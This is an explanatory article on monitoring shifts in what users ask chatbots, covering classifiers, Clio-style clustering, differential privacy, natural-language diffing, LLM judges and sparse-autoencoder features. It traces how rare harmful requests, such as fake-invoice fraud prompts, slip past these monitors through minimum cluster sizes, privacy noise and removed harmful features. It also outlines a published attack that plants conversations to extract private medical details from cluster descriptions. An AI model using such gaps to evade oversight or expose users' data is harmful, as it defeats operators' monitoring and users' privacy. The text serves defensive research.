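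The check measures only whether the generator and the classifier apply the categories consistently. If both misapply "research" in the same way, their labels will still match, and only a comparison with human labels can reveal the error.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) compared a language model's labels with human labels in *How People Use ChatGPT*, a separate study with the same title as OpenAI's. They analysed 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and one of the authors labelled 194 conversations by hand. The model agreed well with the human labels when it sorted conversations into work, coursework and personal use (a kappa of 0.82). It agreed less well when it sorted them into asking for information, requesting a task, and expressing feelings or reflections (0.55). The model found 78% of the expressive conversations, but only 35% of those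 it labelled expressive really were. At those error rates, if the model labels 20% of all conversations expressive, the true share is about 9%.

Classification errors distort a comparison over time less when their rates stay constant. Suppose the office's classifier correctly labels 90% of formula requests and wrongly gives the same label to 2% of other prompts. If the true share of formula requests rose from 5% to 12%, the measured share would rise from 6.4% to 12.6%, which is a similar increase.

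### Shifts that people can read

The main advantage of labels is that anyone can understand the results, so a product manager can act on them without knowing anything about embeddings or kernels. Counts, Chen and colleagues (*AI in the Enterprise*, 2026) classified 5.3 million prompts to Microsoft's workplace chatbot between June and September 2025, also without reading any. Requests for information fell from 38% to 33% of prompts, while requests to edit or improve text rose from just under 22% to 28.5%.

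The reason for a shift is harder to establish. Counts and colleagues suggest that users are moving away from treating the chatbot as a search engine. They also note that they measured shares, so the number of information requests may not have fallen. A change in who uses the product could also explain a shift, as Hicke and Tomlinson found on Bing Copilot.

An operator can test that explanation by following the same people over time. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared the first three active months of 449 users with their last three and found that the share of their conversations labelled expressive rose by 13.7 percentage points. Newcomers could not have caused this rise. The same analysis is not possible with ProxyDrift's daily totals because they do not link interactions to users.

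### A changed labelling model

A language model that assigns labels can be updated, and the new version may label the same prompts differently. If the share of other prompts that the office's classifier mislabels as formula requests rose from 2% to 5%, the reported share of formula requests would rise from 6.4% to 9.3% with no change in the prompts. With 1,000 prompts in each set, the z-score would be about 2.4, enough to trigger an alarm.

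To recognise such a change, the operator can adapt the weekly check for silent updates by having the current model regularly relabel a fixed set of human-labelled texts. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses this principle to monitor LLM judges that score a product's answers. One betting test tracks the scores of live answers, and a second tracks the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores on the fixed set. If the second test raises an alarm before the first or soon after it, the monitor attributes the change to the judge.

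When Li replaced one version of Google's Gemini with another, the monitor identified a changed judge in all 60 runs. When Li switched to a stricter scoring prompt, which also distorted the live scores, the monitor was correct in 110 of 120 runs. The fixed texts must be scored often enough for their alarm to come in time. The rule also attributes the alarms to the judge whenever both come close together, so it can miss a real decline in the product that coincides with an update. Li did not test topic or intent labels, but the same reasoning applies to them.

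*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends 30 to 50 fixed texts when there are few categories and 50 to 100 when there are more than five. It suggests that the smaller set can detect a change of 0.05 in kappa. This seems optimistic, because with two equally common labels, such a change corresponds to only one or two texts out of 50. In the office example, the new classifier mislabels an extra 3% of ordinary prompts. A fixed set with 50 ordinary prompts would have about a 22% chance of containing none of these prompts, and one with 100 about a 5% chance.

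The office can avoid the problem by having the new model label all of its March prompts again, provided it has kept their text.

Operators can also create apparent shifts by changing the instructions given to the labelling model. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) warns that a researcher can make almost any result look statistically significant by choosing among models and prompts. It recommends fixing these choices in advance and reporting the results from all of them. A team that rewrites its category definitions after seeing an unwelcome alarm runs the same risk.

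Revising the categories, as Levit and colleagues did, makes new counts incomparable with older ones, and product changes can have a similar effect. According to Anthropic's March 2026 report, the company's programming tool, Claude Code, splits a piece of work into several smaller requests, which the classifier labels as separate tasks. The mix of labels can therefore change when people adopt the tool, even if their work stays the same.

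### Requests that no category anticipates

Nine of ProxyDrift's 21 dimensions include the value "other". Its language dimension names nine languages, which do not include Arabic or Korean. If the product became popular in Korea, the operator would see a rise in "other" but could not tell which language caused it. In the classification used by Counts and colleagues, about 8% of prompts were ambiguous or fell under "other", more than summarizing, planning and meetings combined. A new use could grow to several per cent of traffic inside that group before anyone gave it its own category.

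A new kind of request may also end up in an existing category. *Agentic Clustering* (2026) tested this with 5,500 questions to a virtual assistant, of which 1,000 belonged to none of the 150 intended topics. The classifier correctly marked 891 of these as out of scope, but it placed some of the remaining 109 in a neighbouring category whose description did not cover them. It also wrongly marked 96 of the 4,500 ordinary questions as out of scope. At the same error rates, the office's classifier would mark about 21 prompts as out of scope in March and 26 in October. That difference could easily arise by chance, even though four or five of the 26 prompts marked in October would be the harmful ones.

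The fake-invoice prompts would probably not count as out of scope. ProxyDrift has no dimension for harm, so its classifier would label them as requests for a business email, perhaps an urgent one. The generator would most likely turn these labels into a request for an ordinary email. The new test set could then match live traffic on all 21 dimensions yet contain no attempted fraud.

Adding a category solves the problem only for requests somebody has already thought of. For a study of questions about Excel files, Levit and colleagues added labels for whether an answer depends on a formula, a filter, a chart or cell formatting. In June 2026, Anthropic introduced a classifier that distinguishes more than 30 kinds of output, from recipes to database queries. An operator has no past counts for a new category unless it can relabel its old conversations.

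Broad categories hide new uses in the same way. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella applied OpenAI's 24 topics to their donated conversations, then grouped the same conversations by their embeddings, without predefined topics. The largest group in Pakistan (7.2% of conversations) was translation between Urdu and English. OpenAI's list has a translation topic, but that topic does not record the languages. In Nigeria and Pakistan, the grouping also revealed questions about religion, which OpenAI's list can place in the same category, "practical guidance", as questions about medical symptoms.

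## Grouping conversations and naming the groups with a language model

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found the questions about religion because their groups came from the conversations and not from a list. Anthropic built a system called Clio that works this way on conversations with Claude, so that staff can see what people use the model for without reading what they wrote. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe these steps:

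1. A language model writes a short answer to a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wants done, and leaves out private details.
2. An embedding model turns each answer into an embedding, and k-means groups the embeddings into clusters.
3. The system drops clusters that contain too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A language model reads a sample from each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short description.
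5. A language model checks the descriptions, and the system removes any cluster whose description contains private information.
6. The system groups the clusters into broader ones, so that an analyst can start from a few dozen topics and work down to thousands.

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), who built a simplified copy of Clio, note in *Urania* that summarizing conversations before clustering them helps group those with similar content but different structure. Summarizing also keeps the wording of a long attachment from dominating the embedding.

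To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations in several languages from a known set of topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations are probably messier, and the test did not score the narrow clusters where a new use would first appear. A run on 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81. At that rate, the office could process its March and October prompts for about a dollar.

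Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns against citing the accuracy figures for clusters about a user's feelings or the model's behaviour, because the original tests covered only topics. Claude will find a problem in every conversation if the question asks for one, so Anthropic recommends allowing the answer "nothing notable". The instructions for naming clusters also slightly favour clear descriptions of harm, which can make a cluster sound worse than its typical member. Each conversation goes into a single cluster, although about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics.

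Such errors are hard to notice when nobody is allowed to read the original conversations. Anthropic let three outside research groups use the system, now called Anthropic Insights, on about 250,000 conversations each (Anthropic, 2026). The groups first tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the text. Some questions worked well on WildChat but produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, which contains less casual and creative use.

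### Turning groups into a classifier

TnT-LLM, which Wan, Safavi and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a language model to write a set of labels rather than to name existing clusters. The model drafts the labels from a batch of summarized conversations and revises them as it reads further batches. The model then labels a sample of conversations, and developers train a small classifier on that sample to label the rest of the traffic with less compute.

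The small classifier suits drift monitoring because it stays the same when a provider updates the large model. But it repeats any mistakes in the labels it learned from, and it has no label for kinds of requests that appeared after training, so the operator has to run the first stage again to find them.

*How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (2026) compared TnT-LLM with a method called CLIMB on software engineering text. TnT-LLM's categories were about as good as those defined by people. CLIMB was 15 to 40 times faster and 8 to 49 times cheaper, but did worse when the categories depended on technical inference rather than surface similarity. Telling requests for fake invoices from requests for real ones may be similarly difficult.

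### Usage reports as records of drift

A company that repeats the analysis every few months gets a record, in words, of how its inputs drift. Anthropic's Economic Index is one example. Use of Claude.ai spread over more kinds of task between November 2025 and February 2026. The ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19% of traffic, according to NeuronFeed, while questions about sports, product comparisons and home maintenance became more common.

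Anthropic found this trend by assigning the conversations in each edition of the report to tasks from O*NET, a US government catalogue of what people do in each occupation, rather than by comparing two sets of clusters. It also used fixed categories (work, coursework and personal use) to measure the fall in coursework over the same months.

OpenAI's study of ChatGPT, by Chatterji and colleagues, also used fixed labels. According to *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026), the study used five classifiers with up to 333 labels each, and OpenAI published the results only in totals covering at least 100 users. The share of messages unrelated to work grew from 53% in mid-2024 to more than 70% a year later.

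Clusters can add detail to such trends by showing changes that a broad label such as "programming" would hide. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic found that at weekends, requests to its programming tool about backend architecture and debugging fell the most, while those about AI agents, quantitative trading and games rose the most.

The reports describe shifts better than they explain them. Anthropic noted in September 2025 that usage had changed over eight months in which the models improved, the product gained features and the user base broadened. The sampling method also changed in June 2026, from a single week per edition to a continuous daily sample, so differences between that edition and earlier ones could come partly from the choice of week.

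### Comparing clusters from different months

Suppose the office runs Clio separately on its March and October prompts. In March, all 50 formula requests form one cluster called "Write spreadsheet formulas". In October, the 120 formula requests split into two clusters, "Write spreadsheet formulas" (55) and "Look up values across sheets" (65). Someone who matched the clusters by title would wrongly conclude that formula requests had hardly grown and that lookups were a new use.

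Splits like this can happen even when the prompts stay the same. Anthropic states that two runs on the same data will produce different clusters. Claude may describe the same behaviour in different words, which can spread one topic over several clusters. The system also merges some clusters that are too small to release. Liu and colleagues chose the number of clusters so that each would average about 150 conversations. Under that rule, doubling the traffic doubles the number of clusters and may split topics whose share of traffic has not changed.

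An operator can avoid the problem by keeping the labels fixed. The office would turn its March clusters into a list of categories, have a language model sort the October prompts into them, and cluster only the prompts that fit no category. Anthropic similarly advises using fixed categories to measure how common something is and clusters to learn what each category contains. As with any fixed list, some new kinds of requests would still end up in old categories.

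Another option is to match the clusters after separate runs. The office would embed the titles and descriptions, pair each October cluster with the most similar March cluster, and add the counts of those that match the same one. In the example, 55 and 65 would add to the correct 120. The office must also decide how poor a match has to be before a cluster counts as new. To help set that threshold, it could cluster the March prompts twice and see how well the two runs match, since any mismatch would come from the method and not from the users.

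The office can also cluster all 2,000 prompts together and count how many in each cluster come from each month, so that both months have the same categories. Because the clustering does not use the dates, the chi-square test still works, with a correction for the number of clusters. But when the November prompts arrive, the office has to cluster everything again, and the published figures for March may change. It also has to keep the March text or summaries, which a privacy policy may forbid.

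### The fake-invoice prompts and the minimum cluster size

The summaries could make the five harmful prompts easier to separate from ordinary emails. If the model detects the fraud and writes in each summary that the user wants to impersonate the finance director, the five summaries should lie close together and apart from the rest.

The five harmful prompts would still be unlikely to get their own cluster. At about 150 prompts per cluster, k-means would divide the October prompts into about seven clusters, and it would rarely form one with only five prompts. If the office asked for many more clusters and the five did form one, the minimum cluster size would remove it. Annamalai and colleagues used a minimum of 50 conversations when they tested a local copy of Clio. At 0.5% of traffic, the office would need about 10,000 prompts, or ten months of traffic, to collect 50 harmful ones. If a single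 employee sent them all, the minimum number of accounts per cluster would still exclude them.

Anthropic explains that the minimums are meant to keep rare topics, which might be specific to individuals, from being exposed. The rule that would hide an employee's unusual illness would also hide an employee's unusual fraud.

More likely, the five prompts would join a cluster of about 150 ordinary requests for help with emails and make up 3% of it. The title would probably describe ordinary emails, though it might mention payment fraud because the naming instructions favour clear descriptions of harm. If it did, the office would learn of the problem, but anyone who assumed the whole cluster was fraud would overestimate the amount by a factor of about 30.

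Minimum group sizes matter much less for a large provider. In a sample of 250,000 conversations, a use that makes up 0.5% of traffic appears 1,250 times, and a minimum of 50 conversations per group hides only those uses that make up less than 0.02% of traffic.

### Private details in the descriptions

A cluster description could reveal private information about someone whose conversation is in the cluster. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that formal privacy guarantees are difficult to apply to free text, so Clio applies several imperfect protections one after another. In their own audit of 5,000 conversations, they found no private data in the clusters that reached analysts.

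*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tested how easily such descriptions leak details from the conversations. Mehta generated 3,000 artificial conversations, planted invented email addresses, phone numbers and other traceable strings in many of them, and clustered the conversations. When the descriptions quoted example conversations, 50 of the 52 clusters with planted strings leaked at least one. After Mehta required at least 25 conversations per cluster and removed text that looked like contact details, no planted strings leaked, but the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32.

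The high leak rate is weak evidence about Clio, which instructs its models to leave out private details and does not publish quotations. The perfect result after the fix also overstates how well the filter protects privacy, because the filter searched for patterns like those of the planted strings and would miss a description such as "the only dentist in a small village".

Annamalai and colleagues tested Clio's design more directly. They added invented medical conversations, the targets, to 1,000 WildChat conversations and ran their local copy on the combined set. They played an outside attacker who submits specially written conversations to the chatbot and later reads the published descriptions. The attacker knew a person's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted to learn the person's disease.

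When the copy ran on Qwen models, the attacker recovered the disease from 65% of the target conversations, the figure given in the paper's abstract, and was almost never wrong. With Claude models, for which Anthropic wrote Clio's instructions, the attacker answered for only 17% of targets, but always correctly. A stronger attack, which used a language model to interpret the descriptions and guessed when unsure, was right for 39% of targets, compared with 22% for guessing without the descriptions.

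Larger samples gave more protection. With 100,000 conversations and Claude models, the attacker recovered the disease for 2% of targets, even when the attacker knew five symptoms. Across the four families of models tested, the automatic privacy check flagged none of the 163 descriptions that had revealed a disease, and it gave more than half of them its best rating.

Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem to Anthropic, which acknowledged the risk, commented on how feasible the attack was and listed protections it was exploring. In August 2026, Anthropic published its own assessment. The company considers planting conversations possible but impractical, because outsiders do not know the research question or the dates in advance, and their conversations would have to be picked in random sampling and then pass automatic and human review. Anthropic also gave a team at Imperial College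 London two weeks to identify users from the descriptions it was about to publish. The team identified nobody but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users substantially.

Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit does not rule out their attack. The Imperial team worked from finished descriptions, so it could not have planted anything. Outside researchers also know their own study's design beforehand, and they or their acquaintances could use that knowledge. This answers Anthropic's point about secrecy but not its point about sampling. The attack has not been tried on the live system. The remaining risk depends mostly on how many conversations an attacker can get into the sample. Raising the minimum makes the attack harder, but it also hides more of the rare uses from the people who monitor them.

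### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one conversation can affect what an operator publishes. Adding or removing one conversation can change the probability of any possible result by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. With ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7. A smaller ε gives more privacy. Systems enforce this limit by adding random noise to their counts.

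Liu and colleagues' system, Urania, adds noise when forming clusters, counting their members and selecting keywords for each cluster. A language model then writes each cluster's description using only the keywords, not the conversations. At the loosest privacy setting, its descriptions covered 72% of the topics that the simplified copy of Clio found in the same public chats. At the strictest, they covered 8%, and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300.

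A language model chose Urania's descriptions over the other system's in 62% to 70% of comparisons. But when it scored the descriptions separately on how well they summarized individual conversations, both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5.

Annamalai and colleagues also tried their attack on a version of Urania. With Claude models and ε = 25, 48% of the attacker's confident answers were correct, compared with 100% against Clio. The formal guarantee is almost meaningless at such a high ε, so the noise gave more protection in this test than the guarantee ensures.

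*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026), a newer system, loses less detail. It sorts conversations into a hierarchy of categories and publishes an artificial table with similar statistics. At ε = 1, an AI agent that could see only the published results answered 63% of factual questions about WildChat correctly with SHIP, 35% with a differentially private method that uses fixed labels and 6% with Urania. The comparison favours SHIP because SHIP is given in advance the kinds of questions analysts will ask. Its categories also have three levels, like those in the answer key, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge may help it.

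SHIP discovers a category in the data only if its count, after the addition of noise, exceeds a threshold:

τ = 1 + σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − δ)

σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 10 and δ = 0.00001, the threshold is about 44. A count of five fake-invoice prompts would pass it about once in 18,000 attempts. To cover categories missed this way, SHIP has a language model propose more from general knowledge. The model might well propose "payment fraud", but with this much noise, a count of five would be indistinguishable from zero.

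Repeated monitoring weakens the privacy guarantee. Liu and colleagues protect single conversations and leave protecting whole users and updating clusters over time to future work. If the office published a report with ε = 1 every month, an employee with one conversation in each would have a total ε of 12 after a year. Clustering all months together weakens the guarantee further, because every new run uses the March conversations again. Frozen labels avoid this, since the office can reuse a published list and add noise only to the new counts.

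The conflict between differential privacy and finding rare prompts follows from the definition of differential privacy, so no algorithm can remove it. Suppose a report with ε = 1 mistakenly mentions payment fraud in 0.1% of months that have none. Five fraudulent prompts can raise that probability by a factor of at most e⁵, or about 148, so the report would mention the fraud at most about 15% of the time, ignoring δ. To catch such prompts reliably, the office needs a separate check that examines every prompt, such as a safety classifier, and it has to keep the results out of the published report.

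## Describing the difference between two sets of prompts in sentences

Cluster titles summarize what the office's staff asked for in each month, but somebody still has to compare the titles to find out what changed. Natural-language diffing is more direct because it uses a language model to look for sentences that are true of more texts in one set than in the other.

Distance measures do not describe how two sets of prompts differ. Seegmiller and Preum noted this limitation in their own scores after measuring shifts in WildChat. They then examined a few pairs, each with a typical prompt from the reference set and a new prompt unlike that set. In one pair, the older prompt asks for ten short tweets about a beach, and the newer one begins with an instruction to format the answer in markdown. Such pairs can suggest what to look for, but they cannot show that requests for markdown became more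 common, since every month has some unusual prompts.

*What is different between these datasets?* (Babbar, Guo and Rudin, 2024) also argues that people need to know how data has changed, not just that it has. Its toolbox explains most differences through examples, such as a typical item that is rarer in one dataset. For text, it uses a language model to write attributes that people can understand.

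### The validity of a description

Let A be the October prompts, B the March prompts and h a description. T(h, x) is 1 if h is true of the prompt x and 0 if it is false. The validity of h is the share of A for which it is true minus the share of B for which it is true:

V(h) = average of T(h, x) over A − average of T(h, x) over B

For "asks for a spreadsheet formula", V is 0.12 − 0.05 = 0.07. For "asks for an email that gets a colleague to pay a fake invoice", V is 0.005.

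A description can have a high V and still be useless. "Was sent in October" has a V of 1, but the office learns nothing from it. V also does not show how common something is. A rise from 5% to 12% and a rise from 50% to 57% both give a V of 0.07, so an operator should report the two shares as well.

### Proposing and verifying descriptions

Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, built an early system for this task. Their language model, GPT-3, could read only about 2,000 tokens at once, so it could not see whole datasets. They divided the work between a model that proposes descriptions and a model that verifies them:

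1. A classifier learns to tell the two sets apart and picks out the texts it is most confident about.
2. GPT-3 reads five texts from each set and completes a sentence that begins "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1". Repeating this with different texts, some of them chosen at random, gives 60 candidate descriptions.
3. A question-answering model reads 400 random pairs, each with one text from either set, and decides which text fits each description better.
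4. The system keeps the five descriptions that best separate the sets.

The classifier helps when the two sets of prompts overlap. Five random October prompts would include no formula request 53% of the time, and GPT-3 would be unlikely to propose a description of formula requests without seeing one. The classifier would mostly pick out formula requests, because there are too few fake-invoice prompts for it to learn from.

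The verifier's score is closely related to V. If a description is either true or false of each text and ties count as half correct, the chance of assigning a random pair correctly is (1 + V) / 2. For formula requests, this chance is 53.5%, barely better than guessing.

Zhong and colleagues tested the system on 54 pairs of text collections for which people had written a description. They counted a success if one of the system's five descriptions had the same or nearly the same meaning as the human one. A smaller version of GPT-3 succeeded 7% of the time on its own and 31% with the verifier. Training both models on examples of descriptions and matching texts raised this to 61%, and using the largest GPT-3 as the proposer raised it to 76%.

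Some descriptions were more accurate than the documentation that researchers had relied on. Several papers had used the SUBJ dataset to test whether models can tell subjective from objective sentences. The system described the two classes as quotes from film reviews and film plot summaries, which is how the dataset's creators had collected them. For a spam dataset, its description was that spam contained more hyperlinks. Zhong and colleagues then trained a spam filter on that dataset and tested it on ten of their own work messages that contained links. The filter marked all ten as spam, but it marked none as spam after they removed the links.

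These comparisons were easier than those needed for most input shifts. One set might be nearly all film reviews and the other nearly all plot summaries, whereas only 12% of the office's October prompts are formula requests.

### Goals and held-out texts

A difference can be real but irrelevant to the user. If many of the staff switched from English to French, a language model would probably describe the change of language, even if the office wanted to know about tasks. To address this, *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a task called D5, in which the proposer is also given a goal written by the user. The system develops its descriptions on half of each set, and people check them on the other half.

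One test used 300 generated pairs of text collections that differed both in a way relevant to the goal and in a more obvious, irrelevant way. With GPT-4 as the proposer, the system's top description matched the relevant difference 27% of the time. This rate fell to 15% without the goal, 8% without verification, and 5% without either.

The researchers also assembled 675 realistic problems, such as comparing reviews by first-class and economy passengers. The system produced 3,296 descriptions that passed its own significance test (p ≤ 0.001). Checking all of them by hand would have cost too much, so the researchers chose 21 that were relevant and seemed likely to hold up. Crowdworkers judged fewer than 200 texts for each, at a total cost of about $1,500. Thirteen descriptions passed a Benjamini-Hochberg test that limits the expected share of false discoveries to 10%. The other eight may still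 be true, because samples this small can miss real differences. The success rate among the 21 is weak evidence about the remaining descriptions, because the 21 were chosen partly for seeming likely to hold up.

Chance can explain only a few false descriptions. The system tested 60 candidates in each direction for each problem, about 81,000 in all, and a limit of 0.001 would let through about 80 by chance. The limit gives no protection against a judge that makes the same mistake on thousands of texts. For the five descriptions that Zhong and colleagues discuss in detail, the language model reported a larger gap than people did every time:

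| Description | Texts compared | V according to the model | V according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls for fair treatment of immigrants | Speeches by Obama and Trump | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Calls illegal immigrants criminals | Speeches by Trump and Obama | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Has an informal tone | Errors of two language programs | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Mentions lack of legroom | Reviews of a low-price airline and its parent | 0.38 | 0.16 |
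| Mentions children or family | Happy moments of women and men | 0.11 | 0.08 |

Sampling error is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since the two figures in the first row are about four standard errors apart. Selection may have contributed, because the system keeps descriptions for which the model's figures show a clear gap, and this favours descriptions for which the model's mistakes happen to widen the gap. The model's figures had a rank correlation of 0.71 with people's, so they are more useful for choosing which descriptions to check than for reporting how large a difference is.

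### Descriptions inside a statistical model

Two months are enough to find a change but not to follow a trend. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Datasets in Words*, extended the approach to texts that arrive over time. In their model, the probability of a text x is proportional to

exp(w₁T(h₁, x) + … + w_K T(h_K, x))

A positive weight w makes texts that fit the description h more common. The weights change gradually over time, and a program searches for the K descriptions that best account for how the texts change.

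The program starts each description as a direction in embedding space because, unlike a sentence, a direction can be improved in small steps. It then sorts sample texts along that direction and asks a language model what distinguishes the texts at one end. After that, it repeatedly replaces the least useful description.

The researchers tested this on artificial streams of news articles whose topics, places and languages changed in known ways. They measured how well the learned descriptions picked out the same articles as the true descriptions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method scored 0.64, compared with 0.40 for a language model that only read samples and proposed descriptions. Shuffling the articles, which removed the information about time, lowered the method's score to 0.47.

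Zhong and colleagues also ran the time-series model on 1,000 real WildChat queries with K = 4 and found that a growing share asked for writing, such as stories based on given prompts. This is direct evidence that the approach can describe changes in user traffic, but the sample is small, with fewer than 80 queries a month if spread evenly over WildChat's 13 months. The trend could also reflect a change in who visited the free chatbots. The method is slow because a language model has to compare many texts with many candidate descriptions, and some of the descriptions it produces are redundant.

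### Errors of the judge

All of these methods depend on a judge, and judges make mistakes. Suppose the office's judge recognises 90% of the prompts that fit a description and wrongly accepts 3% of those that do not. The expected results for 1,000 prompts a month are:

| Description | Truly fits, March | Truly fits, October | Judge accepts, March | Judge accepts, October | True gap | Measured gap |
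|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a spreadsheet formula | 50 | 120 | 74 | 134 | 7.0 points | 6.1 points |
| Asks for an email to get a fake invoice paid | 0 | 5 | 30 | 34 | 0.5 points | 0.4 points |

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the general relationship. If q₁ is the share of true cases that the judge accepts and q₀ the share of false cases that it rejects, then

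measured share = (q₀ + q₁ − 1) × true share + (1 − q₀)

The last term is the same in both months, so it cancels when the office subtracts one share from the other. The measured gap is therefore the true gap multiplied by q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 0.97 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.87 here.

The judge wrongly accepts about 30 harmless prompts each month, and random variation alone typically changes the difference between the months by about eight prompts, so the expected difference of four from the harmful prompts is too small to detect. A reviewer could still read the 34 prompts that the judge accepted in October and find four or five attempts at fraud. The description could therefore be used to search for such prompts even though its V is too small to measure, but somebody would first have to think of the description.

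Dividing the measured gap by 0.87 corrects it on average. The office needs human-labelled prompts to estimate the judge's error rates. If it used 100 formula requests and 100 other prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about 3.9 to 10.1 points, compared with 4.6 to 9.4 for a perfect judge.

Estimating the October share on its own is harder, because an error in q₀ no longer cancels. The same 200 labels would give a margin of about ±4.2 points. Most of the uncertainty comes from the false positive rate, since 88% of October prompts are not formula requests. Lee and colleagues recommend collecting more labels of whichever kind reduces the uncertainty most. With 500 labelled ordinary prompts instead of 100, the margin would fall to about ±3.0 points.

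A shared correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates in both sets. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studied what happens when this is false, using judges that graded two models' answers to test questions. On biology questions, q₀ + q₁ − 1 for one judge was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. A shared correction could confidently favour the less accurate model in these tests.

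The same problem could arise when comparing two months of prompts. Suppose that in October more people attached spreadsheets to unrelated requests, and the judge's false positive rate for formula requests rose from 3% to 6%. The corrected gap would then be about 10 points instead of 7. Fiedler recommends estimating the judge's quality separately for each side of a comparison, which here means labelling prompts from both months.

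### Comparing features from a sparse autoencoder

Checking 60 descriptions against 2,000 prompts takes 120,000 judgements. A sparse autoencoder can check a text for thousands of properties at once.

As a language model reads, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. A sparse autoencoder is a network that turns this list into a much longer one, in which most entries are zero, and then reconstructs the original:

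a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

Here x is the list of activations, a is the longer list and x̂ is the reconstruction. W and b are numbers learned in training, and σ is a simple function that helps to set most entries of a to zero. Because few entries can be active at once, many of them represent something recognisable, such as a mention of dogs. Researchers call these entries features.

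Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, use features to compare collections of text:

1. A "reader model", Llama 3.3 70B, reads every text. The texts can come from people or from any other model.
2. A sparse autoencoder built by the company Goodfire converts the reader's activations into 65,536 features, of which 61,521 have labels.
3. For each feature, a program subtracts the share of texts in one set that activate it from the share in the other. This is V(h) with a feature in place of a judge.
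4. A language model writes new labels for up to 200 features with the largest differences and condenses them into at most ten descriptions, which an LLM judge then checks.

In one test, the researchers compared film descriptions from one genre with descriptions from others. In another, they compared chatbot answers with versions rewritten in a different tone. They scored, from 0 to 1, how closely the top five features matched the known difference. The features averaged 0.75 for films and 0.80 for tones. When the researchers asked GPT-5 directly for the main difference, its answers scored 0.90 for films and 0.78 for tones, so the features had no clear advantage when the difference was simple.

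They did better in comparisons of how several models answered the same prompts. For example, they showed that Grok 4 asked users to clarify ambiguous requests more often than nine other models did. On average, a judge verified larger gaps for the method's descriptions than for those from two language-model baselines. The method also used between an eighth and about half as many tokens as the baselines.

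Using features saves more tokens when the operator can reuse them often. Comparisons among many models took 3.5 million tokens with features and at least 25 million with the baselines. Comparing just two models took 0.7 million with features and 1.3 to 1.7 million with the baselines. The office's first comparison of March with October would be like the two-model comparison, but the office could store the March features and compare them with every later month. These figures are in tokens, whose price varies from model to model.

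The researchers analysed only texts shorter than 2,048 tokens because of a limit in Goodfire's software. Requests on the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied averaged about 5,800 input tokens, so an operator with similar traffic would have to shorten many prompts or run the models another way.

### Missing features for harmful content

The resulting descriptions would probably not mention the fake-invoice prompts. Jiang and colleagues considered only features whose frequency differed by more than three percentage points, and these harmful prompts can change a frequency by at most 0.5 points. A lower threshold would admit many more features that differ by chance.

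A suitable feature may not exist either. Jiang and colleagues note that Goodfire had removed "a significant portion of harmful features", which may explain why about 4,000 of the 65,536 have no label. The removal makes the set a poor choice for safety monitoring. Fraudulent requests might still activate features for emails, invoices or urgency, but the operator would see a rise in ordinary business topics. The researchers also repeated experiments with sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma models, so an operator is not limited to Goodfire's features. Before relying on any set, the operator can run known harmful prompts through it and check whether relevant features activate.

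Unusual combinations of features may be more informative than individual ones. Jiang and colleagues measure how strongly two features i and j occur together with normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI = ln[p(i, j) / (p(i)p(j))] / −ln p(i, j)

Here p(i) is the share of texts with feature i, and p(i, j) is the share with both features. NPMI is 0 for unrelated features and 1 for features that occur only together, even if they are rare. The researchers added ten artificial texts with odd combinations of features, such as Croatian with many emojis, to 990 ordinary texts. The feature method recovered these combinations. A language model that read the texts found them only in some runs when the researchers shuffled the order of the texts.

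Suppose one feature detects impersonation and appears only in the five harmful prompts, while another detects invoices and appears in 50 October prompts, including those five. Their NPMI is ln(20) / ln(200), or about 0.57, which is a strong association but slightly below Jiang and colleagues' example cutoff of 0.6. A lower cutoff would produce more false leads, since 61,521 features form almost 1.9 billion pairs. The search also fails if the impersonation feature is among those that Goodfire removed.

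### Language models and sparse autoencoders compared

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested whether a better language-model method could match the features. They collected two models' answers to the same 1,000 WildChat prompts. In their improved baseline, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, and a program groups similar differences by their embeddings. A language model then summarises each group in one description. The program discards any group in which fewer than 65% of the differences point to the same model.

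The researchers checked the descriptions on 500 further prompts. For each prompt, a judge decided which answer fitted a description better, or that neither did, without knowing which model the description was supposed to fit. Frequency is the share of prompts for which the judge chose an answer, and accuracy is the share of those choices that matched the expected model. Kempf and colleagues object to combining the two in a single gap, as earlier work had done:

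gap = frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1)

A description that applies to 10% of prompts and is always right has the same gap, 0.1, as one that applies to every prompt and is right only 55% of the time.

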